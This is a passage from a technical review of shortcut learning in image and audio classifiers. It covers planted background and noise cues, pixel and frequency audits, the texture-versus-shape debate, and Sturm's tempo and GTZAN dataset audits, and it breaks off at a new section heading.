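*SpurAudio* attributes much of the loss to the length of the vectors. Adding a background mostly shortened a recording's vector and changed its direction less. Suppose the prototype for coughing is (4, 0) and the one for sneezing is (1, 1), and a new background shortens a cough's vector to (1.5, 0). The vector is now 2.5 from the coughing prototype but only 1.1 from the sneezing prototype, so the prototype head labels the cough a sneeze. A cosine classifier compares only directions, so it still labels the cough correctly, because the vector points towards the coughing prototype and is 45 degrees from the sneezing one.

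The explanation fits the small network fairly well. The linear classifier, which is sensitive to length, lost 12.7 points, and the cosine classifier lost 6.0. On CLAP, the linear classifier lost 8.5 points and the cosine classifier lost 8.7. It had no clear advantage on the other three large models either. The researchers also apply their explanation to these large models, but if changes in length had caused most of the loss, the cosine classifier should have done much better. The backgrounds probably changed the direction of the vectors too, as the researchers concluded for a mid-sized network.

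On the large models, label propagation lost the least accuracy, between 1.5 and 2.6 points. It links new recordings that have similar vectors and spreads the labels along the links. The new recordings therefore help determine where each class lies, so the backgrounds of the five labelled examples matter less. The method needs a whole batch of recordings at once, so a classifier that handles sounds one by one can't use it. On the small network, label propagation also lost very little, but its accuracy was poor to begin with, and on the shifted test it was less accurate than the prototype head.

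### Liquids with speech and dogs with clocks

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted cues by choosing clips in which a second sound already occurred, rather than by mixing sounds. The clips came from AudioSet Strong, a collection of recordings with the start and end of each sound marked. In one dataset, for instance, every clip of liquid also contained female speech, but no clip of applause, dogs, birds or cars did. A comparison dataset had the same clips for the other four classes, but liquid clips without female speech. They built such a pair for each of the five classes and trained a classifier on each dataset.

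The reported score is the average of the classifier's recall (the share of clips it labels correctly) on the target class and its recall on all other clips combined. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Target and cue | Trained with the cue: tested with it | Trained with the cue: tested without it | Trained without the cue: tested with it | Trained without the cue: tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
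| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

The score for liquid fell from 0.847 to 0.579. The other four classes had identical clips in both tests, so their recall could not have changed, and recall on the liquid clips must have fallen by twice as much, or about 54 percentage points. Without female speech, the classifier recognised between 16 and 46% of the liquid clips. The classifier trained without the cue did equally well on both sets of liquid clips, so neither set was harder than the other.

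That comparison changes the size of the drop for the other pairs. For birds the drop was 0.176, but the classifier trained without wind also did 0.083 worse on the windless clips, which must have been harder. Subtracting this leaves a drop of 0.093 due to the training. The same calculation gives 0.124 for cars and 0.173 for applause, where the adjustment makes the drop larger because the clips without laughter were easier. Each test used about 50 clips per class, so these differences are uncertain and the order of the three could easily change. For dogs the adjusted drop is 0.029, and Bolaños and colleagues found no significant difference between clips with and without a clock in their own test (p = 0.433).

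Differences in reliability can't explain why the classifier learned to use speech and not the clock, because all five cues were perfectly reliable in training. Dogs may be so easy to recognise that the classifier did not need the clock. But applause was even easier for the classifier trained without a cue, and the one trained with laughter still relied on the laughter.

The remaining explanation is availability. A clock's ticks are short and often quiet, and this classifier averages its internal features over the whole clip, which would dilute the ticks' effect. Speech and laughter tend to be louder and last longer. This is plausible, but Bolaños and colleagues did not measure how loud or long the cues were. Someone could test it by mixing in the same clock at several volumes and seeing at what volume a classifier starts to rely on it.

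Choosing real recordings makes the cues realistic but gives less control than mixing. Clips that contain both water and a woman's voice may come mostly from kitchens, so the classifier could have learned the room's acoustics instead. The second half of the study makes that less likely. A program silenced different parts of each clip to find the moments that most affected the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models then described those moments, and another language model collected the recurring descriptions. A description counted only if at least three of the six models supported it.

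For the classifiers trained with cues, this procedure produced "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquid. For birds it produced only "continuous sound", which could be wind, and for dogs it produced nothing related to clocks. It also revealed an unplanned cue in the classifier trained on applause without laughter. There it produced "beep", which the researchers traced to music in half of the clips they examined. The captioning models described short pieces of this music as beeps.

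### Marking the genuine or the fake recordings

In work on fake speech, researchers have planted cues that listeners might not notice at all. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, altered every recording of one class in ASVspoof2019 and left the other class alone. They tried five alterations:

- compression to MP3 and back, at a random quality
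- white noise at a random level
- a random change of loudness
- replacing some of the non-speech sections with digital silence
- µ-law encoding, a telephone standard that stores each sample with fewer levels

In the matched test, the same class carried the mark as in training, and in the swapped test, the other class did. For a Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical detector, a mark of white noise reduced the equal error rate from 7.9% to almost zero in the matched test. In the swapped test the rate was almost 100%, far worse than guessing, which means the detector ranked nearly all the fakes as more genuine than the genuine recordings. Shim and colleagues also tested two neural networks, but the printed error rates for the two are identical in every condition, so at least one set is probably a misprint.

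Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, added controls to separate reliance on the planted mark from ordinary damage to the recordings. They also tested AASIST, a neural network that processes the waveform, trained with RawBoost, which randomly filters recordings and adds noise to make a detector more robust. The table shows the equal error rates for detectors trained with the mark on the fakes. The control detectors were trained on unmarked recordings and evaluated on the same swapped test.

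| Mark | Mixture model: matched | Mixture model: swapped | Mixture model: control | AASIST: matched | AASIST: swapped | AASIST: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 32.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| MP3 | 0.0% | 97.9% | 61.3% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| Silenced non-speech | 0.6% | 90.5% | 87.2% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 1.8% |
| µ-law | 0.4% | 82.0% | 12.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
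| Loudness | 7.8% | 9.0% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 2.4% |

White noise is the clearest case. With noise added to the genuine test recordings, AASIST had an error rate of 13.3% when it had trained on unmarked data and 100% when it had trained on data with noise added to the fakes. The planted link accounts for nearly all of that difference. With non-speech silenced, the mixture model's error rate was already 87.2% without planting. It had apparently learned the silence cue in the original dataset, and the planted mark made little further difference.

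Loudness had a weak effect, probably because it was a poor cue. The new levels were random, so many unmarked recordings could have been just as loud as the marked ones. µ-law encoding was an excellent cue for the mixture model but useless to AASIST, although both were trained on the same recordings. The availability of a cue must therefore depend on the detector as well as the sound. The two detectors differ in their inputs, their design and the use of RawBoost, and the experiment does not show which of these differences mattered.

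The effect also depended on which class carried the cue in training. AASIST's error rate in the swapped test was 27.1% when silenced non-speech marked the fakes, but 1.9% when it marked the genuine recordings.

Both studies also fitted a regression to the detectors' scores to estimate how much weight the mark had. If d is the difference between the average scores of genuine and fake recordings without the mark's influence, and β is the influence of the mark, the difference is

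d + 2β in the matched test, and d − 2β in the swapped test.

For the mixture model with white noise, d is 0.12 and β is 0.533 standard deviations of the score, so genuine recordings score 1.19 higher on average in the matched test and 0.95 lower in the swapped test. The regression is only a rough summary. For µ-law, it predicts that genuine recordings still score slightly higher after the swap, but an error rate of about 80% implies that most of them scored lower.

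Sahidullah and colleagues marked either all or none of the recordings of a class in the training data. They varied the share of marked recordings in the test data, and the error rates changed gradually with it. Cues in real datasets are usually not perfectly reliable, so a similar experiment with partly marked training data would be more informative about them.

Their other case study was on speaker verification, where they could not plant the cue, so they selected test pairs instead. The equal error rate was 0.39% when the two recordings of the same speaker came from the same YouTube video, and 2.63% when they came from different videos. The pairs of different speakers were the same in both tests. The system may have been recognising the room and the microphone. But a person's voice also varies from day to day, so some of the increase would occur even in a system that used only the voice.

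### How far images and sounds can be compared

Networks relied on planted cues in both images and sounds. LeNet followed the background almost every time when each digit had very few backgrounds, and AASIST followed white noise just as completely. Networks hardly used some other planted cues, such as 64 backgrounds per digit or the ticking of a clock.

The sizes of the effects are much harder to compare. Hidayat's test and *SpurAudio* both have conditions with four backgrounds per class. LeNet's accuracy was 37.5% on the reassigned backgrounds, while the small audio network with the prototype head lost only 10.8 points. But LeNet made thirty passes through training data containing the misleading link, whereas the audio network's only exposure to the link was in 25 labelled examples. The tests also differ in their numbers of classes and measures of accuracy, and any of these differences could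 explain the gap.

### Repairs for cue reliance

One way to repair an image classifier is to retrain only its last layer on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. This worked well in Vasudeva and colleagues' digit-and-object experiment. Another way is to give more weight during training to groups that break the pattern, such as waterbirds over land. A well-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation, focuses on the group the classifier currently handles worst. Hidayat notes that this method needs group labels, so someone has to record the background of every training picture.

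None of the audio experiments above tested these repairs in the form used for images, and Sahidullah and colleagues leave training on biased data to future work. Audio researchers do know of the image methods. *Beyond Silence* (2024), a paper on fake-speech detection, cites two of them, Learning from Failure and SelecMix.

Bolaños and colleagues' experiment, however, comes close to testing whether refitting the last layer helps. All their classifiers used the same frozen, pretrained encoder, and only a small network on top of it learned from the clips. Training a classifier without the cue was therefore equivalent to replacing the top network of the biased classifier with one trained on cue-free clips. This raised average recall on liquid clips without speech from 0.579 to 0.829. The encoder's output already contained the information needed to recognise liquid, but the biased top network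 had not used it. Refitting might work less well if the encoder itself had trained on the misleading link, as the image networks had. It also took about 400 cue-free clips per class, as many as the original training.

Repairs that don't require knowing the cue have had mixed results. Hidayat averaged the predictions of eight LeNets trained from different starting weights. With eight backgrounds per digit, accuracy on the shifted test rose from 71.3 to 88.4%, and the share of answers that followed the background fell from 26.9 to 16.3%. (The ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds, and a correct answer on those also counts as following the background.) Averaging won't remove a cue that every network has learned, and with four backgrounds per digit it raised accuracy only from 37.5 to 42.1%.

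Random alterations during training are a common remedy in audio, but AASIST's results with RawBoost suggest they are unreliable. The augmented detector was not misled by µ-law encoding but still failed completely on white noise, even though RawBoost adds noise to recordings. RawBoost adds noise to both classes, so the planted noise still distinguished them.

Collecting more data can strengthen a misleading cue. Rubio and colleagues measured how well simple properties of a recording separate real from fake speech in ASVspoof 2019, then added the training data from the newer ASVspoof 5. Non-speech sections separated the two classes more strongly in the combined training set than in the 2019 set alone. The ASVspoof 5 organisers had trimmed these sections in the test recordings but left the difference between real and fake speech in the training recordings.

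## Audits of trained image classifiers

An audit tries to find out which features a classifier uses after training on ordinary data, rather than on data with deliberately planted cues. Auditors can hide most of a picture and check whether the classifier still gives the same label, remove or insert a cue they suspect it uses, or test it on pictures from another source, such as a different hospital.

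### How few pixels are enough

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident of its original answer. Their program hides pixels one at a time by replacing each with the average value over all pictures. At each step it tests every remaining pixel and hides the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. The last pixels left matter most to the network's answer, and the program keeps as many of them as it needs to hold the confidence above a threshold.

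For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes about half a million calls to the network. A 224 by 224 pixel image would need more than a billion, so for ImageNet the researchers used gradients to rank all the pixels at once, then hid the pixels in batches. This faster version still guarantees a sufficient final set, but the set may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, classifiers needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about fifty, to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza they followed the plate and the table behind it, and in a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo. Four people who saw only the selected 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures named the right class 19% of the time.

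The networks classified pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels about as accurately as whole pictures, but the program had chosen those pixels to preserve each prediction. To test whether the pixels contain real information about the class, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced pictures alone. These networks were 92.5 to 95.0% accurate on reduced test pictures, close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on whole ones. However, the original network had also guided the choice of pixels in the test pictures, so the choice itself may reveal that network's prediction.

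A control with random pixels avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels were 50 to 54% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Fifty scattered pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the class, though much less than the selected pixels seemed to.

A set of pixels that was enough for one network to classify an image was usually not enough for another. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it. A second ResNet18 with different starting weights classified only 25.8% of the same reduced images correctly, and two networks with other architectures classified 29.2% and 27.5%. The sets of frequencies that FreqReX found for music clips transferred about as poorly between genre models.

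### Sufficient areas in different architectures

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a program for pictures from the group behind FreqReX. ReX divides a picture into four random parts and tests all 15 ways of showing at least one of them. It then subdivides the smallest combination that keeps the original label and tests again, down to areas of about ten pixels. After twenty runs with different random divisions, it ranks the pixels and extracts a small set that still gives the original label. ReX requires only that the label stay the same, whereas Carter and colleagues also required high confidence.

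The table shows the average share of the picture in these sets. Pascal VOC and ECSSD are image collections in which people have outlined the objects.

| Pictures | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Pascal VOC | 4.3% | 3.6% | 22.1% |
| ECSSD | 4.2% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet with part of the picture covered | 3.0% | 3.0% | 14.0% |

The transformer needed roughly five times as much of the picture as the two convolutional networks. On ImageNet, six of the seven other explanation tools that the researchers ran on all three models also found larger areas for the transformer than for ResNet50. But the areas varied widely between tools. For ResNet50, they ranged from 3.3% with ReX to 67% with KernelShap. Each figure is only an upper limit on the smallest area the network needs, so comparisons between networks are meaningful only when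 they use the same tool. The researchers tested only one transformer and did not explain why its areas were larger.

On Pascal VOC, 55 to 64% of the area that ReX selected was inside the object's outline. On ImageNet, however, Carter and colleagues found that the pixels their program selected were concentrated along the borders of the picture, and concluded that the network relied heavily on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10, their slow and fast searches selected pixels in different places for the same kind of network, and the way the program broke ties caused one cluster along the bottom edge. The position of one sufficient set of pixels is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the background.

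### What a sufficient set leaves open

An image, like a recording, can have several sufficient sets, each enough on its own to produce the label, so finding one does not show that the classifier ignores the rest of the image. ReX found four such sets in a photograph of a starfish. Hiding any one of the four might leave the label unchanged, so a removal test can also miss evidence that the classifier uses.

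Hiding most of a picture also produces an image unlike the training data. When Carter and colleagues hid a random 95% of each CIFAR-10 picture, five ResNet20 networks trained on whole pictures averaged 9.98% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. If the networks had guessed independently on each of the 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation would have been about 0.3 points. The networks probably gave nearly every picture the same label, and any single label is correct for exactly one test picture in ten.

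If the network has a default answer, as some genre classifiers seemed to, a tiny sufficient set for a picture of that class may reflect only the default. The 99% threshold rules this out unless the network is also very confident of its default.

Training on incomplete pictures makes masked ones less unfamiliar. When Carter and colleagues hid a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing, the networks needed larger sufficient sets. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary test pictures but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. The larger sets suggest that part of the original result came from the unfamiliar masks, although the new training may also have changed which features the networks used.

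### Frequency shortcuts

Auditors can also keep a few of the frequencies in a picture and discard the rest. In 2023, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues did this in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* with a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most. By their definition, a network has a frequency shortcut for a class if it still classifies filtered pictures of that class correctly and also assigns many filtered pictures of other classes to it.

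This kind of filter leaves over a thousand waves in a 224-by-224-pixel image, so the test examines a cue rather than a single coordinate.

ResNet18 recognised 96% of the whole zebra pictures and 80% of the filtered ones. With the zebra filter, it also labelled 11.8% of the pictures of other classes "zebra", compared with 0.2% before filtering. With the container ship filter, it still labelled 54% of the container ship pictures correctly, but it also labelled 18.9% of the pictures of other classes "container ship". It labelled none of the filtered wagon pictures correctly.

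The network may have mislabeled the filtered pictures as zebras because of the frequencies that remained, or because "zebra" is its default label for heavily filtered pictures. Checking how often the filters for other classes produce "zebra" would help distinguish these explanations. An unfiltered example supports the first. The network classified a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence, and a blend of 40% zebra cloth and 60% horse as a zebra with 97% confidence.

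Changing the network or its training removed some shortcuts and introduced others. ResNet18 recognised 80% of the filtered zebras and 8% of the filtered airliners, while the larger ResNet50 recognised 16% of the zebras and 54% of the airliners. After training with AugMix, which randomly alters and mixes pictures, ResNet18 recognised only 16% of the filtered zebras, but its recognition of filtered container ships rose from 54% to 88%.

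Wang and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts transfer between architectures, but their figures for container ships don't support this. They base the conclusion on a vision transformer that recognised many pictures through filters computed for a ResNet18. The ResNet18 recognised only 6% of the ships through its own filter, while the transformer recognised 92%, so the transformer was evidently not using a shortcut that the ResNet had learned.

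Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) search for groups of frequencies in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* They divide the spectrum into blocks, try many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and keep the selections that give the lowest loss. They then repeat this with smaller blocks inside the best selections. After six rounds, about 5% (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remain. The search took 198 hours. Ranking frequencies individually would take about 8,500 hours on the full thousand classes of ImageNet, and it would miss groups that matter only in combination.

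On the ten-class subset, the new search found frequencies that preserved the label of 88% of the airliners and 90% of the oxen. The old search had reached 8% and 2% with ResNet18, so its low figures were not evidence that the network lacked shortcuts for those classes.

With all thousand classes, "window screen" was the only class above 90%. ResNet18 recognised 94% of the filtered window screens but only 66% of the whole pictures. The 2025 study's only measure of a shortcut is the share of the class's filtered pictures that are still labelled correctly, so a network that labelled almost every filtered picture "window screen" would score just as well. A window screen is also a fine, regular mesh, so a few strong frequencies nearly describe the object itself.

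The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test pictures were blurred or noisy, because most of the texture survived. They did worse on the shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys.

### Removing or inserting a suspected cue

The patterns from a keep-only test often have no name, but when auditors can name a suspected cue, they can edit it directly. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, using Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a line of text with the picture's origin.

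They audited a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on horses. To locate the evidence, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score f(x) among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

For some horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's shares were concentrated on the tag, while the network's were on the horse and rider.

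Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output significantly but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". This test is better evidence than a map of pixel shares because it changed only the suspected cue. When the researchers grouped the maps automatically, they found that the classifier also recognised horses by the horse and rider, and by objects such as wooden hurdles.

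The same grouping revealed that the neural network had a shortcut of its own. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

### Colour patches in skin photographs

ISIC is a public collection of photographs used to train skin cancer detectors. Some include coloured patches for calibrating the camera. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard network on such photographs and tested whether it used artefacts like these patches. The editorial *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Approaches"* reports that the patches made the network's predictions unreliable,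 and that inserting patches into all the pictures largely removed the shortcut.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) ran a similar test on five fine-tuned networks in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. In their training data, 47% of the benign lesions had a patch and none of the 1,571 malignant ones did. ResNet18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 37% with one inserted. Across the five networks, accuracy on the worst group of pictures ranged from 12 to 42%, and both vision transformers did worse than all three convolutional networks.

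The patch lowered ResNet18's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the network missed 43% of the malignant lesions even without the patch. Only 12% of the training images showed malignant lesions, which may have biased the network toward classifying lesions as benign.

Le and colleagues also refitted ResNet18's last layer on data with equal numbers of images from each group. The share of malignant lesions recognised rose to 75% without a patch and 51% with one, a gap of 24 points, which was no smaller than before. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%. Refitting seems to have made the network more likely to classify lesions as malignant without making it less dependent on the patch. Switching off the units that responded most to patches before refitting narrowed the gap only to 21 points.

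### Testing at another hospital

The pneumonia detector that identified hospitals from marks on their X-rays shows why auditors test medical classifiers on data from other hospitals. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A detector that uses only the hospital's mark, and gives X-rays from the first hospital a higher score, has an AUC of 0.76 on the combined data. On X-rays from either hospital alone, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

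Scoring each hospital separately would therefore expose this detector even without data from a third hospital. A test at a new hospital can also expose cues that vary among patients at the original hospitals but not at the new one. But the new hospital may have different machines, patients and rules for recording a diagnosis, so a lower score there could be due to domain shift. To show that the detector relied on a mark, an auditor has to cover the mark or move it from one hospital's X-rays to another's.

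### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

The longest dispute about what image classifiers use concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four convolutional networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The reported measure is

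shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape and n_texture are the numbers of answers that matched the shape and the texture. Answers that matched neither do not count.

People's shape share was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its shape share rose to 81%, so the preference for texture was not a fixed property of the architecture. Training only on the repainted pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones gave 76.7%.

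Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network's choice between two conflicting cues does not show how well it would do without one of them. They also criticise the pictures. The transferred textures brought colours and pieces of outline with them, and they covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

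Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

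| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy with smoothed textures but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, had the results closest to people's.

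The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the manipulations were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements, a 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, as judged by edges and gradients, while almost the same smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. The stronger manipulation may account for part of the larger drop. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. Neither problem explains why the basic ResNet50 did so much worse than people on the same shuffled pictures.

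The two studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, and count a crowd of bottles as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the form of a bottle's neck as local shape. Both sets of results would fit a network that recognises small parts but makes little use of their arrangement. Such a network would classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, perform fairly well on images cut into nine pieces and shuffled, and fail when the cuts go through the parts.

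Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They showed the conflicting pictures to ImageNet networks and let the networks choose among all their classes. On average, 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so about three quarters matched neither. A ratio also does not show how well a network recognises either cue, since 8% shape and 2% texture give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. They object that Burgert and colleagues' measure also depends on ratios and does not fully account for fine texture.

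Kim and colleagues' own test uses clean pictures of shapes and textures from 20 classes. A network's score on each picture is the reciprocal of the correct label's rank, so a correct label ranked second scores 1/2. ResNet-50's texture share was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting pictures.

That near-even result depends on which classes represent each cue. Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. Easier shapes or harder textures would have changed the share. To support the test, they show that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise the shape score. This is reasonable evidence that the score responds to shape, but it does not establish which score would indicate equal reliance on shape and texture.

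The most important cue also varies with the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet50 design on medical and satellite images and repeated their tests. Losing accuracy when colour was removed was most characteristic of the medical classifiers, in a field where stains and skin tones help with diagnosis. Satellite classifiers lost much more accuracy than the others when the filter smoothed away texture. Fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns, so texture is a legitimate cue for those classes.

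## Audits of trained audio classifiers

In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, Sturm (2014) tested three music classifiers with excellent scores and concluded that they did not use musical knowledge. His tests change something that should not matter to the task and check whether the answers change. A "horse", as Sturm (2014) explains in *On horses in MIR*, only appears capable of a human feat and works by "using irrelevant characteristics". The term refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Controlled experiments showed that it was reacting to slight, involuntary movements of the people asking the questions. Music researchers made this comparison before Lapuschkin and colleagues used the name in 2019 for image classifiers like the one that recognised horse pictures by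 their source tag.

### Rhythm classifiers that follow the tempo

One of these systems classified seven dance rhythms with 88% accuracy. Sturm reports in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that slight changes in tempo reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. The rhythm labels in its dataset were closely correlated with tempo, so a program could seem to recognise rhythm by measuring tempo well.

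In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) examined a neural network for the same task in more detail. The network's input measures how closely ten seconds of music resemble the same music shifted in time, which captures regular beats but little about instruments. The network correctly labelled 190 of 206 test recordings from BALLROOM, a collection of dance-music excerpts.

Sturm stretched or compressed each of these 190 recordings in steps of 1%, without changing its pitch, until the network's answer changed. Tempo changes of at most 6% reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and similarly small changes corrected the 16 original errors. Raising or lowering the pitch by up to 16%, with the tempo fixed, had little effect.

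This test searches for a harmful tempo for each recording separately, so it resembles an attack that can change only one number. It shows that the network is sensitive to tempo, but a classifier that also used other evidence might fail the same test. Sturm's other experiments are better evidence that the network relies on tempo, because they set the tempo in advance. When he gave cha-cha recordings a tempo of about 95 to 96.5 beats per minute, the network labelled all of them "rumba", and at 129 to 130.5 it labelled all of them "tango".

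He also made artificial recordings that contained only a repeated burst of noise. The network labelled many of these confidently, and the label depended on how fast the bursts came. Making every third burst louder, as in the one-two-three of a waltz, did not make the network more likely to output "waltz".

Tempo does not explain all of the network's labels, so Sturm describes the cue as something closely related to tempo. He generated 6,020 random drum patterns at 168 to 176 beats per minute, the official competition tempo for jive. The network gave 447 of them its maximum confidence, but it labelled only 128 of these "jive", along with 122 "waltz" and 79 "tango". Waltzes have an official tempo of 84 to 90, so the network may have processed the patterns as if they were at half speed, but that would not explain the tango labels, because tango's official tempo is 124 to 132.

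Whether tempo is a spurious cue depends on the task, as it did for birds and water. Someone choosing a dance for a song could reasonably use tempo. Sturm objects that BALLROOM's creators wanted to identify repeated rhythmic patterns, and that competition rules for tempo do not define musical styles. Several recordings in the collection also break those rules.

A follow-up study on Latin music, *El Caballo Viejo?* (2015), found that tempo changes of at most 6% again greatly raised or lowered a classifier's performance. The cue is less certain here, because the study attributes the result to some low-level property of absolute timing, while Sturm wrote a year later that tempo did not seem to be linked to the labels in that collection. Qin and Lerch (2019) ran a similar test in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifting the pitch of recordings to see whether a genre classifier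 depended on how the instruments were tuned.

### The faults of GTZAN

For genre classifiers, many of the problems come from GTZAN, the collection that Kelly and Chockler used for their single-frequency experiments. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, identified most of the clips and listened to all of them. He found 50 exact repetitions, 21 further clips from recordings already in the collection, and 93 labels that were wrong by a measure based on how listeners tag the music online. The last 25 seconds of one reggae clip are useless. GTZAN had already appeared in a hundred published studies, but outside his own group's work, Sturm found only five that showed signs that anyone had listened to the collection.

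Sturm estimates that a classifier that recognised every genre perfectly would agree with about 94.5% of GTZAN's labels. A higher score might therefore mean that a classifier had learned the mistakes in the labels.

The repetition of artists matters more. All 100 blues clips come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae clips come from Bob Marley. A random split puts most artists in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then label a test clip correctly by recognising a singer, a band or the sound of an album.

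Sturm tested five classifiers on GTZAN, using both random divisions into training and test sets and a division that kept each artist in only one set. Separating the artists reduced accuracy by 7 to 25 percentage points. The classifier with the largest loss had been significantly better than three of the other four, but was no longer significantly different from two of those three. This contradicts the common defence that GTZAN's faults affect all systems equally and so leave comparisons fair. *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?* (2014) reports that accounting for the repetitions in GTZAN also dramatically changed a neural network's results.

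The genre models used in the single-frequency experiments may also have reached part of their published accuracy by recognising artists or repeated clips, depending on how their developers split the data into training and test sets.

But an artist is less specific than a hospital's metal tag. Voice, instruments, studio and recording equipment all change together from one artist to the next, so this test cannot show which of them a classifier used. Another weakness of the comparison is that separating the artists changes the training set as well as the test set, as Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019) point out in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*. The two accuracies therefore come from different classifiers tested on different clips, some of which may be harder.

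An audit can keep the trained classifier fixed and change only the test. One way is to choose which recordings go into the test set, for instance by excluding every artist in the training data. The other is to alter the recordings, so that the experimenter can compare results on the same clips before and after. Alterations can change a recording's tempo or remove a frequency band, but they cannot change who is playing.

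### Sound below 20 Hz

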